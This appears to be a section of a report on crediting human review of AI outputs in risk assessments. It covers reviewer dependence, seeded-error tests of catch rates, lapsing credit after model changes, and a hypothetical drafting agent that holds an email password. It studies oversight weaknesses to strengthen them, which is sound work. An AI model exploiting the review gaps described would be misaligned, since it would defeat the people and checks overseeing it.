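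Whaley and Kelly say that using a different person does not guarantee independence, because an organisation's culture can give different crews the same mindset. They consider new information the best way to break dependence, if it is good enough to change someone's view of the case. The benefits office could give the second caseworker the payslip and the rules, but not the tool's summary or the first caseworker's decision.

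THERP and its successor have different defaults for dependence. THERP treats small steps as dependent unless analysts can justify treating them as independent. Whaley and Kelly want analysts of larger events to look for a compelling reason before assuming dependence, such as misleading feedback, no feedback or heavy workload. By that standard, analysts could easily justify assuming dependence between two caseworkers who read the same summary in a hurry and rarely learn how their cases turn out.

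An organisation that can run a test can measure the dependence between reviewers instead of choosing a level. For example, it can give two reviewers the same 60 seeded errors separately and count how many both miss. If each misses 12, and 6 of those are the same errors, the joint miss rate is 10%. This falls between the rates for moderate and high dependence and gives a reduction factor of 10, before any allowance for the small sample.

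### Which evidence earns which credit

No standard says how much credit a given amount of evidence deserves. An assessor could use a scale like this one:

| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| A written policy that staff review outputs, or training certificates | None |
| Records showing that reviewers have the time, source documents and authority they need | None yet, but a test is worth running |
| Published studies of similar reviewers | None by themselves; they help to judge whether a test result is plausible |
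| A test of the organisation's own reviewers outside normal work | The lower end of the interval, up to a factor of 2 |
| Seeded errors in normal work | The lower end, for the kinds of error that the organisation seeded |
| Seeded errors in normal work, with specialists re-deciding a sample of real cases | The lower end of the measured reduction in errors, up to a factor of 10 |

Every credit on the scale should also allow for wrongful overrides. The two limits are matters of judgement. The limit of 2 for a separate test allows for the extra attention people pay when they know they are being tested. The limit of 10 matches the credit commonly given in LOPA to an operator who has a clear alarm, and giving a reviewer who has no alarm more credit than that would be hard to justify.

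The benefits office has better evidence than most because it re-decided a sample of real cases, but that evidence supports crediting human review with very little risk reduction. At the cautious end of the office's estimate, review reduces risk by a factor of only about 1.2, and almost none of that reduction remains once the office counts the wrong payments that caseworkers caused.

For the records in the second row, Ghanem offers indicators that an organisation can audit, including the reviewer's catch rate without AI help, the median review time compared with the time available, the length of the queue and the share of decision records with missing information. To check vigilance, Ghanem would track the catch rate on seeded errors over time and compare the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing,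 whatever the written process requires. Ghanem would not count a person as oversight if they lack the competence, information or time for the decision.

These indicators make a good checklist, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own. It also requires reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, although newer trials with physicians found no clear benefit from this. An organisation that skips that step can still earn credit if its measured catch rate is good.

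### The case for giving no credit

Some assessors would leave human review out of the calculation. Green's rule is to treat oversight as ineffective until someone shows that it works. Most organisations would get no credit under this rule, because they have never tested their reviewers.

One can also argue for giving no credit, even after a good test. The catch rate depends on workload, staffing and attention, which change from week to week, while the number in the assessment stays the same until somebody edits it. Managers may also use the credit to justify buying a less accurate system. And the risk reduction that tests usually support does little for the worst hazards. If a tool would cause nine fatal overdoses a year without review, and review cuts that by a factor of 3, three people still die each year. That is still too many for an organisation that can't accept nine deaths, so it needs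 a safeguard that blocks the dose.

The argument against crediting human review goes too far if it covers every hazard. An assessment that never credits review would treat a careful check against source documents the same as a one-click approval, so managers would have little reason to pay for the careful check. It would also overstate the residual risk, which could lead an organisation to reject a system that is safer than its current process.

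A sensible compromise is to record the risk twice, first without review and then with the credit that the evidence supports. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, follows this order. Before considering any controls, it assesses the risk of the use itself, based on the agent's autonomy and transparency, whether its actions are reversible and what could happen to patients. It then treats human review as a control, which the organisation has to validate as part of the workflow and which can't make the underlying use count as low-risk.

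Burugupalli and colleagues also base the first figure on what the agent could do if controls failed. Suppose an agent drafts emails to trial sites and a person approves each one, but the agent holds the password for the email account. Before controls, it has the same risk as an agent that sends emails by itself. An assessor who started from the normal workflow would count the approval step twice, once in describing the agent as a harmless drafting tool and again as a mitigation.

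The framework draws on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts, and its developers applied it to four kinds of pharmaceutical work, such as choosing sites for a trial. They haven't yet shown that different assessors using it would reach the same rating. The two-step record is still useful because whoever accepts the residual risk can see how much of the claimed safety depends on reviewers staying alert.

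### When the credit lapses

A measured catch rate applies only to the reviewers, system and pace of work that were tested. If any of these changes, the organisation needs new evidence before it can keep crediting review with the same risk reduction.

A new model is the clearest reason to reassess the credit, because it may make different errors. Ghanem would measure the coincident-failure ratio again after every change of model, vendor or fine-tuning. That is hard when a supplier updates its model every few weeks, so the deployer should find out before signing the contract whether it will be told about updates and can delay them. The system's performance can also shift without an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of medical AI, lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices and coding systems among the causes. The credit should therefore expire on a set date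 even if the model hasn't changed.

Higher volume leaves reviewers less time for each case unless the organisation adds staff, so a catch rate measured at the old pace no longer applies.

New reviewers have no test results. Suppose six reviewers share the work equally, the assessor credits them with a cautious catch rate of 68%, and two of them are replaced. If the assessor gives the replacements no credit until they have taken the test, the team's catch rate falls to about 45% and its risk reduction factor falls from 3 to 1.8, so the office has a good reason to test new reviewers in their first weeks.

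A falling catch rate is harder to recognise, because small monthly samples vary by chance. With ten seeded errors a month and a true catch rate of 80%, reviewers will catch six or fewer in about one month in eight. If the organisation suspended the credit after every such month, it would often do so when the catch rate hadn't fallen. It could instead recalculate the interval from the latest 60 seeded errors. If reviewers catch 40 of them, the lower end is 54% and the credit drops to a factor of about 2.

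The assessment should specify in advance what happens if the credit given to human review is no longer justified, because stopping a system is much harder once people depend on it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes this for medical AI. It would tie a system's authority to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence from where the system is used, and withhold, downgrade or suspend that authority when the supporting conditions fail. For example, a tool that prepares prescriptions for a doctor to release could go back to only suggesting treatments, and the doctor would write the prescriptions. The paper is a viewpoint article, and its examples don't establish that such systems are safe.

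Hospitals may rarely collect the evidence this requires. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The review team published a six-point checklist that covers governance from design to maintenance.

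Yesil's headline overstates this finding. A study can leave out an arrangement that existed, and doctors may have kept checking individual outputs without any formal mechanism. But if a hospital tested its reviewers only before launch, its assessment should give the date of that test and the model version tested, and the credit for human review should lapse when the hospital installs the next version.
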